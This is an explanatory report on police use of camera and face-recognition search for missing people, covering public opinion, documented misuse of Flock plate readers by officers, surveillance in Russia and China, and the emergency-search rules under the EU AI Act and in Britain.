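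Moscow enforced Covid isolation with 105,000 face-recognition cameras, according to Zalnieriute. Privacy International's *Facial recognition changes power balance of protests* notes that police there have reportedly also used face recognition to arrest people who might be on their way to protests. This is a less clear example of function creep, because Moscow police had already used face recognition to trace a lone protester in 2019, before the pandemic gave the authorities a more acceptable reason for the system.

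London police used live face search at a protest for the first time on 16 May 2026, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026). A scandal can also lead officials to expand a system. After officers on Jeju falsely closed missing-person reports, the governor promised more AI monitoring and wider coverage of the coast and walking trails (Seoul Shinmun, *제주지사 “가짜 뉴스 신속 대응…CCTV 보존 30일→60일 이상 늘릴 것*, 2026).

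Still, "always" is too strong. Britain's Covid contact-tracing app shut down in April 2023 as the emergency receded. It kept records of close contacts on users' phones, so police had no central store to request. Singapore's government said in June 2020 that its app's data were purely for contact tracing, then acknowledged in January 2021 that police could obtain them for criminal investigations. Neither app used cameras, and two cases prove little, but they suggest that a system's design may matter more than the promise that comes with it. Police can request data from a city-wide index, as they could from Singapore's app.

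### Public streets, suspects and families

One reply is that streets are public, so anyone may look at a woman there, remember her and tell the police. Tunick (2009) describes how American courts have allowed video surveillance on this ground, reasoning that people can't expect their whereabouts to be private when anybody could see them. It seems odd to forbid using a computer to detect what a shopkeeper may notice, especially when a life is at risk. Phone companies also hold a more continuous record of most adults' movements than any camera network does.

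This works well for a single sighting but less well for a collection of them. Fifty strangers may each see the woman once in a day, but none of them knows her route, and they would have to find one another to reconstruct it. Hartzog and Selinger call this kind of protection obscurity and treat surveillance as its loss. Ferguson's *Video Analytics and Fourth Amendment Vision* also argues that video analytics actively searches, since the software sorts and classifies nearly everyone and everything in the picture. Face searches are also harder to avoid than phone tracking, which people can escape by leaving their phones at home.

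Police also say that they look only at suspects, as Michelle Iezzi told NPR. AI search gives this reply some support, because an officer who reviews footage by hand watches hours of strangers, while the software may show only a few likely matches, so officers see fewer innocent people. Even so, Essex police scanned 2.2 million faces in 2024 and 2025 and made 117 arrests, or one for about every 18,800 faces, according to Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly*. Whether the scans harmed the people scanned depends, again, on whether harm requires a person to look at them.

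Families of missing people have the most compelling reply, which is that one person may die if a search is slow, while the loss of privacy is spread over millions. Children can be at risk as well as patients. In Biometric Update's *More missing children than transparency in UK police live facial recognition watchlists*, Acheson, a Home Office director, argues that many children who run away from care homes face sexual and criminal exploitation.

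The index is like insurance in that everyone gives up some privacy for the chance of being found. On Jeju, the software helps find about one resident in 58,000 each year. Over an 80-year life, that is a chance of roughly one in 700, and police would have found some of those people anyway. Many would accept that trade, but it is worse for people with reason to fear the police, and it gets worse for everyone as the index is used for more purposes.

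Some critics accept the families' claim. Liberty, a British civil-liberties group, would let police use face recognition to search for missing people and abduction victims if someone independent approves it. It disagrees with the police mostly about the other uses.

### What the public accepts

The Home Office survey asked about four uses of face recognition:

| Use by police | At least sometimes acceptable | Always acceptable |
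|---|---|---|
| Comparing a suspect's picture with police photos | 97% | 36% |
| Live search for vulnerable people | 91% | 31% |
| Live search for suspects | 88% | 24% |
| Photographing someone in the street to check their identity | 84% | 17% |

In the first column, acceptance of searches for vulnerable people and for suspects differs by only three points. This weakens the argument that extending a missing-person system to crime betrays the public, at least in Britain, because most people would have accepted both uses. Acceptance of live search varied much more by place, from 81% at airports and 64% at protests to 44% at hospitals, 38% around places of worship and 37% on residential streets. A confused patient usually sets out from a residential street, so a search for a missing person often has to begin where people accept live search least.

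More people support police use of face recognition than trust the police to use it responsibly. The psychologists Kay Ritchie and Katie Gray, writing for the University of Reading, report a January 2026 survey of 1,001 people in England and Wales. In it, 89% supported the technology for missing-person searches and the same share supported it for criminal investigations, but only about 55% trusted police to use it responsibly. That trust stood at 63% in 2020, although the earlier sample covered the whole UK. Biometric Update's *Scottish public support the use of biometrics in policing commissioner survey says* reports 72% support for police face recognition in public spaces, up six points since 2021. But Big Brother Watch's *Londoners increasingly sceptical of facial recognition technology* (2026) reports an 8% rise in scepticism in a year.

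The Home Office's scenarios did not include a city that stores searchable records of everyone's movements, so its results can't show support for one. People may also approve of a system for a purpose it hardly serves. *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London* (Garbett, 2026), a critical report by a London Assembly member, finds that police use the technology mainly to make arrests for theft and do not use it to find missing people.

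### Consent given in advance

People at risk of getting lost could agree to a search before they need one. South Korean police already let families register the fingerprints and photo of a child or a relative with dementia. British police use a form called the Herbert Protocol, where carers record a patient's habits, former addresses and favourite places. Someone in the early stages of dementia could go further and authorise a camera search and name the people who may request it.

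Advance consent would solve a problem specific to adults, whom South Korean law makes hard to track because they may have chosen to leave. The police proposal to track missing adults as they do children would weaken that protection for all adults. Advance consent would lift it only for those who agree, so a woman who had left a violent husband would still be protected.

Consent can also go out of date. A woman who consents at 70 may insist at 78 that she isn't lost and doesn't want to go home, and philosophers disagree about whether her earlier wishes should take priority over her present ones. The search only gives officers her location, though, and they can still consider what she wants when they find her.

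Her signature permits the search for her, but the software also has to process data on thousands of people who signed nothing. Letting them opt out would hardly work, because the system would have to recognise people in order to ignore them. A live search comes closer to solving this problem because it can discard everyone else's data at once, but it can't show which way a patient has already gone.

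Someone who can consent to a camera search can also agree to carry a locator, which records nobody else's movements. Some people with dementia will leave the locator at home or take it off, and others get lost before anyone has noticed their condition. For them, a camera search may be the best hope. A city that offered locators first could justify its index by their needs alone.

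## Misuse by police, governments and intruders

Most documented misuse of city cameras involves number plates rather than faces or clothing. American police have used plate readers for years, the software logs each search, and public-records laws let outsiders request the logs. Few other camera systems leave such evidence, so these cases are more useful for learning what people do with access than for estimating how often they misuse person search.

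### Officers who track people they know

In 2024, a police chief in Georgia was using Flock's camera network to look up the car of his ex-girlfriend, Marci Bakely of Jefferson, a nearby town. He searched for her plates and her teenage daughter's about 600 times, often between midnight and 4 a.m., according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). Bakely could not understand how he always knew where she had been. She put up cameras around her home and had a mechanic check her car for trackers three times. State agents arrested the chief on stalking and other charges in November 2025, and he died before trial.

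The newspaper found in police and court records that authorities had charged or accused at least 50 officers of misusing plate readers, 46 of them with Flock's system. In 26 cases, investigators or prosecutors said the officers were spying on wives, girlfriends, exes, the exes' new partners or women they wanted to meet. Slashdot's *Five Police Officers Criminally Charged for Misusing Flock Cameras in Indianapolis* (2026) reports that the newspaper's count had reached at least 100 police employees by late September. The count doubled in seven weeks, probably because more people were looking, since many of the searches were months or years old.

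Some officers are accused of running thousands of searches each. *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests*, a list kept by the Institute for Justice, a US civil-liberties law firm, includes an officer in Lufkin, Texas, accused of more than 10,000 searches for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. A deputy in Greenfield, Indiana, faces over 400 felony charges for more than 6,000 searches. Scripps News' *Kentucky officer accused of using police cameras to track ex* (2026) reports the arrest of an officer over more than 2,000 searches. In what appears to be the same case, the Institute for Justice says the woman already had a protection order against him.

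Officers also search on behalf of others. San Jose police fired one who had allegedly tracked a domestic violence victim for her abuser. In Charlotte, North Carolina, police arrested an officer accused of looking up an undercover investigator's car for a drug suspect, a case listed in the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026). (ALPR stands for automated licence plate reader.)

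Punishments for misuse vary widely. A California deputy who stalked his former fiancée, partly through Flock searches, got six years in prison for that and other crimes. A Florida officer got five years' probation and a $618 fine. An Idaho sheriff who repeatedly searched for his wife's car said he was checking the system's reliability. The state's attorney general brought no charges, explaining that Idaho law does not make plate-reader misuse a crime in itself.

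### Agencies with another purpose

Police can also use shared cameras for purposes that the town paying for them never agreed to. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* found that local police were running Flock searches for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. Officers included immigration terms in the stated reason for more than 4,000 searches. That number may overstate immigration enforcement, because many entries name Homeland Security Investigations, a branch of ICE that also investigates other crimes, as 404 Media points out.

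Flock had no contract with the Department of Homeland Security, but in August 2025 its chief executive acknowledged limited pilots with two of the department's agencies and said that some of Flock's public statements had been inaccurate (Langley, 2025, *Ensuring Local Compliance*). Out-of-state agencies searched San Francisco's plate data more than 1.6 million times. Some of those searches were for immigration enforcement, which California law forbids, though the total doesn't show how many.

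Protesters and critics of the police also appear in the logs. 404 Media's *Cops Used Flock to Monitor No Kings Protests Around the Country* describes records obtained by EFF showing that more than 50 federal, state and local agencies ran hundreds of searches connected with protests, including the large "No Kings" demonstrations against President Trump in 2025. An officer looking for someone who had assaulted a marcher might leave the same kind of entry, so the number alone doesn't prove political surveillance. The purpose is clearer in some individual cases. In Akron, Ohio, police tracked an activist and gave the reason as "activist recording". In Waukesha County, Wisconsin, deputies searched for one man's car more than 100 times, allegedly because he had filed a complaint against one of them.

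EFF also found that more than 80 agencies had used stereotyped terms for Romani people in their searches, including "possible g*psy". Many of the recorded reasons mentioned no suspected crime, and ethnicity alone does not justify a search.

Corvin (2026), in *Flock Camera Logs Show Police Tracking People for Hanging Around*, reports on about 1,200 log entries in which police used loitering labels to pull footage of people in cars and on foot. The entries come from the records of one small town, Plano, Illinois, and police as far away as Georgia made some of the searches. The label they chose, "Curfew/Loitering/Vagrancy Violations", is also an offence category in FBI crime statistics. Because it covers both a man standing outside a shop and a 14-year-old out after curfew, who may be a runaway, the entries don't show how many people police tracked merely for hanging around. They do show that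 police can search cameras hundreds of miles away over a minor offence.

### When the reason given is someone's welfare

On 9 May 2025 a sergeant in Johnson County, Texas, searched a week of data from 17,684 Flock cameras for a woman's car. He then widened the search to a month of data from 83,345 cameras. In both log entries the reason was "had an abortion, search for female".

In 404 Media's *A Texas Cop Searched License Plate Cameras Nationwide for a Woman*, Sheriff Adam King said that the woman's family feared she would bleed to death and that officers wanted to get her to a hospital. "It was about her safety," he said. Flock repeated that police had been looking for a missing person, not a suspect.

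Records that EFF later obtained make the sheriff's account hard to believe. The caller was the woman's partner, and the abortion had taken place more than two weeks earlier. In a sworn affidavit, the lead detective described a "death investigation" of a "non-viable fetus". Investigators asked prosecutors about charging the woman and learned that Texas law did not allow it. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, also concluded that the two-week gap undermined the account.

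Some evidence supports the sheriff. The sergeant wrote that he was worried the partner had hurt the woman and her children. A week after the search, she came to the sheriff's office and reported that her partner had choked her and put a gun to her head. He was later charged. But the sergeant wrote his report nearly a month after the search, when the story was already national news, and did not explain why he had typed "had an abortion". Officers may have been worried about her and investigating her at the same time.

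The search would have been the same with either motive. The sergeant searched cameras in Illinois and Washington, where the law protects abortion access. If he had typed "welfare check", nobody there would have had much reason to question the search. According to a criminal complaint, an officer in Menasha, Wisconsin, admitted searching for his girlfriend's car and recording the searches as "welfare" checks. An investigator's affidavit alleges that he was checking whether she had gone to an abortion clinic. He has pleaded not guilty.

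The person who reports someone missing can be the one they are running from. A violent husband can tell police that his wife has vanished, give them a good photo and describe her coat, and an officer acting in good faith could find her within minutes. Police can reduce this danger by speaking to her first and not telling the husband where she is, but this does not protect her if the officer running the search is her husband or his friend.

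### Russia, China and Hong Kong

In Russia, the best evidence of misuse comes from court cases. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him on Telegram, and a few days later officers stopped him in the metro. A court fined him 20,000 roubles for failing to give notice of a demonstration. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and free expression. Russian law did not require police to record their use of face recognition, so Glukhin could not prove directly that they had used it. The judges accepted that they had, partly because the government offered no other explanation for how police had found him so quickly.

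Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and concluded in 2023 that cameras had played an important part in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. Moscow officially justifies the same system as a way to catch criminals and find missing people.

The strongest evidence from China concerns Xinjiang, the western region where authorities have detained very large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. For *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a phone app that police there used to enter and retrieve data in a central system, which also collected data from cameras and checkpoints. The system flagged people for lawful behaviour, such as using an unusual amount of electricity or often avoiding the front door, and officers then investigated them. In 2022 the UN human rights office found that the detentions might amount to crimes against humanity.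 China says its policies in the region are meant to prevent terrorism.

The New York Times reported in 2019 that police in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, had used software 500,000 times in one month to check whether residents were Uyghurs. Such a search needs no particular suspect, because belonging to the group triggers the alert. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues found that Chinese local governments bought more face recognition after unrest, and that less unrest followed the purchases.

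Much less is known about Hong Kong, where police list national security among the purposes of their new face recognition system. Since 2020 they have arrested more than 300 people for alleged national security offences. There is no documented case of police using the system to find a dissident, but it has been running for less than three weeks. The important unknowns are who is on the watchlist, how often officers cite national security, and what happens to people after an alert.

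The lack of reported police misuse so far is weak evidence either way, because outsiders might not learn of misuse for years. Hong Kong has an administrative code on access to government information but no freedom-of-information law like those used to expose the American logs. Glukhin's case became public because he fought his fine up to an international court, and Hong Kong residents have no equivalent court that can bind their government.

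### Open cameras and leaked searches

In December 2025, 404 Media and two security researchers found at least 60 of Flock's Condor cameras streaming on the open internet. Anyone with the address could watch live, download a month of stored video and change the settings without a password. A stranger could have used the automatic zoom to follow a child across a playground. Flock said a configuration error had affected a small number of devices and that it had fixed the problem. Nobody has shown that a criminal used the feeds, but because viewers did not need to log in, there are no account names to trace.

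404 Media's *Flock Leaked Cops’ License Plate Searches via DuckDuckGo, Bing* reports a second leak, in which ordinary search engines showed officers' reasons for searches and sometimes the plates themselves. A suspect could have learned that police were looking for his car, and a woman's violent ex could have learned that police in a certain town had searched for hers.

Publishing the logs can also be dangerous. 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that some police departments released them without removing the license plates. The records covered about 2.3 million plates and tens of millions of searches. According to 404 Media, EFF also had unredacted files but withheld them to protect the people in them.

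Russia and China have had similar leaks. In 2020 Anna Kuznetsova, a volunteer with a Russian digital-rights group, paid a seller on Telegram 16,000 roubles, sent a photo of herself and received a list of places where Moscow's cameras had apparently matched her face over the previous month. In 2019 a Dutch researcher found an open database belonging to SenseNets, a Chinese face recognition company. It held records on more than 2.5 million people and about 6.7 million locations logged in one day. Kuznetsova's purchase is the most worrying of these cases for person search, because the seller needed only a photo and an insider's access.

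Search logs can also identify the wrong person when someone uses another person's login. A Louisville detective shared his Flock login with a federal drug agent, and an Indianapolis officer allegedly used a colleague's account to track his ex-wife more than 1,000 times. Have I Been Flocked's *Who Is Flock Intelligence?* lists 606 searches of cameras in Dunwoody, Georgia, over five months by an unexplained account called "Flock Intelligence". Many of the queries concerned political expression. The website, which publishes and criticises Flock's logs, is the only source for this. Flock may have been testing whether its filter blocks political queries, but the logs would look much the same if it had run them for other reasons.

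### How the cases came to light

| Case | What exposed it | It could have stayed hidden if |
|---|---|---|
| Police chief in Georgia, about 600 searches | He told his ex-girlfriend, who later found the full number in public logs | he had said nothing |
| Milwaukee officer, nearly 180 searches | His targets looked up their own plates online | the published logs had left out plates |
| Deputy in Pinellas County, Florida, 300 searches | Reporters noticed a pattern in the logs | nobody had asked for the logs |
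| Five officers in Albany, Georgia | An internal audit | the department had not checked |
| Texas abortion search | The reason typed in the log | the sergeant had typed "welfare check" |
| Glukhin's arrest in Moscow | His own court case | he had paid the fine and gone home |

The Institute for Justice studied dozens of cases of police misuse involving romantic interests and found that internal investigations first uncovered only a few. Most surfaced after victims complained to the police, usually about stalking in general. Many victims found out only because the officer wanted them to know. Eva Galperin of EFF told The Washington Post that abusers want to seem all-seeing, which requires telling the victim. An officer who watches for another purpose, such as learning when a house is empty, has no such reason to reveal it.

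Police officers do not always report a colleague's misuse. According to an affidavit quoted in 404 Media's *Cops Keep Getting Arrested for Using Flock to Stalk People*, a Florida officer saw his partner's ex-girlfriend's car on the partner's screen and warned him that he could get in trouble. The partner promised to stop. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal-affairs detective who had been investigating a fellow officer's Flock misuse, after finding that the detective had also misused the system.

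Flock has removed officers' names and the plates they searched for from the logs that agencies share, according to Have I Been Flocked's *Two Tales of Real-World Flock Abuse*. Flock says it did so for officers' safety, and the leak of 2.3 million plates is another good reason for the change. But outsiders now have less information, and a woman in Bakely's position can no longer find her own plate in newly published logs.

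With person search, she could hardly have done so. A plate number is unique and known to its owner, but a log of clothing searches contains entries such as "woman in red coat", which fit thousands of women. She would need to remember what she wore that day and guess how an officer would describe it. Misuse of a tool like FreeForm, which accepts such descriptions, is therefore likely to stay hidden unless the officer confesses, a colleague reports him or someone checks his searches against his cases.

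### Flock's response

Flock announced changes on 13 August 2026, nine days after The Washington Post's investigation. By the end of the year, all police customers must attach a case code to every search. Officers can skip the code in an emergency, but the system will flag the search for review. Police customers must also use Audit Assistance, software that flags suspicious patterns such as repeated searches for one plate. Langley (2026), in *Flock Updates Privacy, Accountability, Security, and Transparency Safeguards*, says the system will also lock out a user whose activity looks abnormal until an administrator has reviewed it. The default storage time falls from 30 days to seven, though existing customers keep their current setting.

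Both main safeguards already existed as options. About a third of Flock's 7,000 police customers had switched on the automatic review, according to The Washington Post's *Flock unveils changes after Post report on police misuse of its network* (2026). Langley said the company had expected local officials to require the features themselves. Max Isaacs of New York University's Policing Project welcomed the change but said the system should have worked this way from the start.

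ACLU's *Despite New Updates, Flock's Creepy Cameras Remain Major Civil Liberties Threat* (2026) describes Flock's earlier attempt to screen searches by their stated reason. In June 2025, Flock began blocking searches with forbidden reasons, such as abortion searches in states that don't allow them. Searches with reasons like "investigation" or even "hehehe" still went through, and a later drop-down menu let officers pick an acceptable reason whether or not it was true. A case code is harder to invent than a reason, but only if someone checks it against the case.

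Flock will also let a city choose which offences outside agencies can search its cameras for. Langley's example is a city that allows searches for stolen vehicles, missing people and violent crime but blocks immigration enforcement. That list is sensible, but anyone willing to lie about the purpose can still search under "missing person". Police need the emergency exception when a patient has wandered off and no case number exists yet, but a dishonest officer can abuse it in the same way by claiming a false emergency.

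In some towns the police chief is also the administrator who reviews flagged searches, and chiefs are among those accused of misuse. Langley hopes mayors and outside agencies will take on more of the supervision.

The new tools have caught some officers. Albany's internal audit led to the arrest of five officers on 21 counts of misusing plate data, according to the Georgia Bureau of Investigation's *GBI Arrests Five Former Albany Police Department Officers* (2026). In Gwinnett County, Georgia, the police department got a new audit system in June that let administrators review searches, and two of its officers face charges of misusing plate data, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Inside the Gwinnett County police audit that exposed license plate data abuse*. Investigators had already arrested a third officer in May for stalking and battery. Some departments went further than Flock. Lufkin disabled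 all its Flock cameras, and Milwaukee took away most officers' access. In Indianapolis, where prosecutors charged five officers, the police chief said their conduct had "crossed into criminal" territory, according to Parks (2026), *Five Indianapolis police officers accused of abusing Flock license plate readers*.

### Known abuse and the number of searches

David Ulevitch, a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, which has invested in Flock, called the number of misuse cases "infinitesimally small". Flock has 140,000 active users, so even if all 100 accused police employees had used its system, they would be about one user in 1,400. Langley says Flock detected over 1,000 missing people in July 2026 alone, though he doesn't say how many police would have found anyway.

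Alleged misuse also makes up a small share of searches. *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup*, from the website Have I Been Flocked, estimates that a town sharing its cameras nationally receives about 150,000 searches a week, or 7.8 million a year. Officers in Lufkin, Greenfield and Kingsville, Texas, allegedly ran a total of more than 21,000 improper searches. Even if all of those had reached one town's log in a single year, they would be under 0.3% of that year's searches.

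These figures include only the misuse that someone noticed. The ACLU observes that nobody knows whether Flock's tools catch 95% of offenders or 5%. At those rates, the 100 known cases would imply a total of about 105 offenders or 2,000 (one user in 70), respectively. A former officer in Niceville, Florida, who was fired for 192 improper searches, told The Washington Post that nearly everyone in his department misused the system. His chief replied that an audit had found only one offender. Both had a motive to shade their accounts, since the former officer would benefit from spreading the blame and the chief from limiting it.

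Search logs are little help in telling misuse from legitimate use. In Norfolk, Virginia, nearly a third of the reasons given for 230,000 searches over two years were "cj", "stolen" or "inv", according to the Institute for Justice. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la", and nobody noticed. An activist group in Joplin, Missouri, found that fewer than 3% of searches there were linked to a criminal case. Most of the others may well have been legitimate, but the log doesn't show which. A town with 150,000 entries a week would need more than 200 hours a week to read them at five seconds each.

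The number of abusive searches is also a poor measure of harm, because looking up a woman's car once can be enough to find her new address. The Florida officer whose partner had warned him later went to his girlfriend's apartment, grabbed her and reminded her that he carried a gun. When she threatened to call the police, he allegedly answered that the police were already there.

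## What the law allows in an emergency

Suppose a woman with dementia left her flat two hours ago on a cold evening, and her son has given the police a recent photo and described her coat. In most places, officers may search the city's cameras for her tonight. Whether they may, and whose permission they need, can depend on whether the software compares faces or coats, whether the video is live or recorded, and whether police or firefighters run the search.

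### The European Union's ban on live search

The EU's AI Act bans police from "real-time remote biometric identification" in places open to the public. Biometric identification means establishing who someone is by comparing bodily or behavioural features, such as their face or way of walking, with a database. "Remote" means the person takes no active part. One example is checking everyone who passes a street camera against the woman's photo. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the ban applies only if the identification is remote, happens in real time, covers a publicly accessible space and serves law enforcement.

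The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, with exceptions. Police may search live for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may also search live to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack, and to find suspects in 16 kinds of serious crime, such as murder and armed robbery, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, for example, police may respond to an attack on a Christmas market by searching for the attacker at nearby railway stations and at the stations where trains from there arrive, but they may not use live search to catch a shoplifter.

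Police may search for the woman's face live only if her country has passed a law that adopts the exception. Each member state may adopt all of the exceptions, some or none. Ireland and Denmark are special cases. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices* that the ban rests on the EU treaty's data-protection article, and both countries have opt-outs from police rules made under that article.

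Under the European Union's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, where a national law allows live searches, police must assess the system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and register it in an EU database. A judge or an independent authority must then approve each live search. The European Commission interprets independence strictly, so a prosecutor who supervises the investigation doesn't qualify. Police need no approval to install cameras capable of face recognition.

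The approval must limit the search to a target, a period and an area, and the Commission says the area should not normally be an entire city. That limit is easy to meet when the family calls early, but after two hours of slow walking the woman could be anywhere in a circle almost a fifth the size of Seoul.

These rules would prohibit much of what London's police do with their vans. The Commission gives the example of a police van outside a football stadium with a watchlist that mixes suspects in serious and minor crimes, people of interest to intelligence officers, and vulnerable people. Some people on the list would justify a live search on their own, but the Commission considers the use illegal because the list is not specific enough and police have no information that anyone on it will be at the match.

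### Searching first and asking within 24 hours

In an urgent case, police may start using the system without approval if they request approval without undue delay and within 24 hours at the latest. The Commission counts the 24 hours from when police switch on the system and it makes its first comparison. A case is urgent if getting approval first was "effectively and objectively impossible". Police will find that hard to show in a country where a duty judge can be reached by phone at night.

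If the judge refuses, police must stop the search at once and delete all the data, results and outputs, including the watchlist if they built it only for this search. If police contest the refusal, a trustee may hold the data until a final decision, and police normally cannot access it.

The 184-minute search in Anyang would have ended long before such a request was due, so a refusal the next day would mainly stop police from keeping the sightings of the woman and everyone else. That is a reasonable compromise in a real emergency, but it does little to deter an officer who falsely claims one, because he would already have the location he wanted.

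Courts have only begun to apply these rules. *Real-life application of AI Actu in practice*, a note by the Czech law firm Dostupný advokát, describes a decision in which the authority considered more than whether the technology worked, including whether the place was open to the public.

### Recorded video in the EU

The ban on live searches doesn't cover recorded video. The Act does not define how long a delay makes a search retrospective, but the Commission considers a delay significant at least when the person has probably left the place. On most streets, searching the past two hours of video for the woman's face is therefore retrospective.

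Article 26(10) of the Act requires police to get approval for retrospective biometric searches for a suspect or convicted person, either beforehand or within 48 hours. The approval must come from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. Police don't need approval to make a first identification of a potential suspect from facts directly linked to the crime. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it. The Act also forbids untargeted searches with no link to a crime, the threat of a crime, or "the search for a specific missing person" (European Union, 2024).

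Police need a specific missing person to search for, but the duty to seek approval mentions only suspects and convicts. Under the AI Act, they could search recorded video for the woman without anyone's approval, but would need a judge's approval to search live video for her. This helps her family, but it is an odd way to protect privacy, since the recordings can show where she and everyone else have been all day. The subtitle of Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) raises the question of whether the live ban is "much ado about nothing".

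Even these modest rules do not apply yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It postponed the duties for the high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which include remote biometric identification, to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The ban on live identification remains in force.

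Until then, the main EU rule on retrospective face search by police is a 2016 directive on police data. It allows them to process biometric data only when strictly necessary, with safeguards, and on certain grounds, such as protecting someone's vital interests. A search for a patient in the cold qualifies on that ground.

The European Convention on Human Rights, which also binds Britain, adds another limit. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the case of the man with the cardboard protester, the European Court of Human Rights required a high level of justification for police face recognition, and the highest level for live use. It found that Russia had not met this standard, because Glukhin's offence was minor and he had endangered nobody. Finding a missing patient is a far stronger justification. But the court also required detailed rules on the scope of such measures and strong safeguards against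 abuse. A government that gives its police only vague powers could therefore lose in court even if a search had a good purpose.

### Does a coat count as biometric?

Software found the man in Anyang from a picture of his back. Whether the EU's ban would cover such a search is uncertain.

The argument for leaving it out starts from the Commission's view that sorting people by clothes or accessories, such as scarves or crosses, is not biometric categorisation. The Commission was interpreting a separate ban on inferring traits such as race or religion from people's bodies, but its reasoning seems to apply here too, because clothes are not features of the person wearing them.

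The case for including clothing search is that the Act's list of features that can identify people includes body shape, posture and gait, and a re-identification embedding mixes all of these with the clothes. The Commission also thinks that tracking a suspect's escape route can count as identification. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) reports that newer draft guidelines confirm a broad definition of biometric data, which includes gait. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the Commission may also assess several components as one system if their combined output influences a decision. A supplier would then struggle to avoid the rules by selling clothing search separately from face search.

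A text search based only on the colour of a coat would probably fall outside the ban. The ban probably does cover live police use of software that matches people by their whole bodies, but a court could decide otherwise. In both cases the images are personal data, so data protection law still applies.

The Commission would ban a system that claims to deduce race from someone's voice, but not one that sorts people by skin or eye colour. Police may filter lawfully collected images by those features. In a text search, an operator can go from a permitted search to a banned one by changing a word.

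### When firefighters or volunteers run the search

The ban on live searches covers only law enforcement, which the Act defines as preventing, investigating and prosecuting crime, carrying out sentences, and protecting public security. In some member states, searching for a vulnerable adult is an administrative matter when nobody suspects a crime. The Commission says a live search in those cases is not law enforcement, so the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's general privacy law, applies instead of the ban.

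The same reasoning applies to rescuers. The Commission's examples are an organisation that looks for missing children and a private one that helps people at risk from floods or wildfires. Neither has police powers, so neither needs a judge's approval under the AI Act. Such an organisation does need approval if police ask it to search on their behalf in a law-enforcement case and direct its work. The guidelines don't cover public fire services, but one with no role in fighting crime should not need approval either. The answer is less clear for a fire service that investigates arson or shares a control room with the police.

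This gap is narrower than it looks, because the GDPR is strict too. It allows biometric processing to save a life if the person whose data is processed cannot consent. That exception covers the woman but not the thousands of passers-by whose faces the software would scan, since they could consent but nobody has asked them. A fire service would probably need a national law permitting the search in the public interest, and it might have to consult the privacy regulator first. Few fire services could arrange all that during a flood, so a country that wants them to use live search has to legislate beforehand.

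### Britain

No British statute deals specifically with police face recognition. Police use their general powers, within the limits of human-rights, equality and data protection law, and the courts have clarified some of the details.

Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, sued South Wales Police over two live facial recognition searches, one in a shopping street in 2017 and one at a protest in 2018. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled them unlawful. The force's policy left officers too much choice about whom to put on the watchlist and where to place the cameras, its data protection assessment was deficient, and it had not done enough to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. But the court rejected Bridges's argument that the searches were disproportionate, so forces could resume them once they had written better rules.

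London's police wrote their own policy on live search, and the High Court upheld it in April 2026. The court's *Press Summary* (2026) says the policy allows live search at hotspots for crime or missing people, to protect events and important sites, and where intelligence suggests that a particular person will be at a particular place. The claimants, Shaun Thompson, whom the software had matched to a watchlist picture of his brother, and Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, argued that officers could still use it almost anywhere. The judges found that the criteria, the required assessments and senior approval kept decisions from depending on "whim".

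The judgment doesn't settle whether live search is proportionate, because the claimants didn't raise that question. They also didn't bring a separate claim under equality law. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The campaign group Big Brother Watch is seeking support for an appeal through its page *Facial recognition fight*.

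Under London's policy, police could search live video for the missing woman with a senior officer's approval, without going to a judge. But two hours after she left, they would have little intelligence about where she was, and her neighbourhood is unlikely to be a missing-person hotspot. They would do better to search recorded video first. Data protection law allows police to process biometric data for this if it is strictly necessary and meets a listed condition, such as protecting someone's vital interests or safeguarding people at risk. Once a camera showed her near a station, they would have the intelligence to justify a live search there.

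Parliament may soon replace this patchwork. The government opened its *Consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2025) on 4 December 2025 and promised to respond within 12 weeks, but it responded on 4 November 2026, almost nine months after the consultation closed. In the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), ministers promise a statute with specific powers and duties for police and other public bodies, and a new independent oversight body. According to the Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), the new body could ask a court to bar a force from using the technology in extreme cases. Police would be able to use face recognition only when they believe "wanted people could be present in an area".

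Read literally, that test would exclude the woman, because nobody wants to arrest her. Ministers probably don't intend this. The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) lists missing people "deemed at increased risk" among the people police may use the technology to find, and EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) reports that the law would cover certain safeguarding work. Naming missing people in the statute, as the EU did, would be safer.

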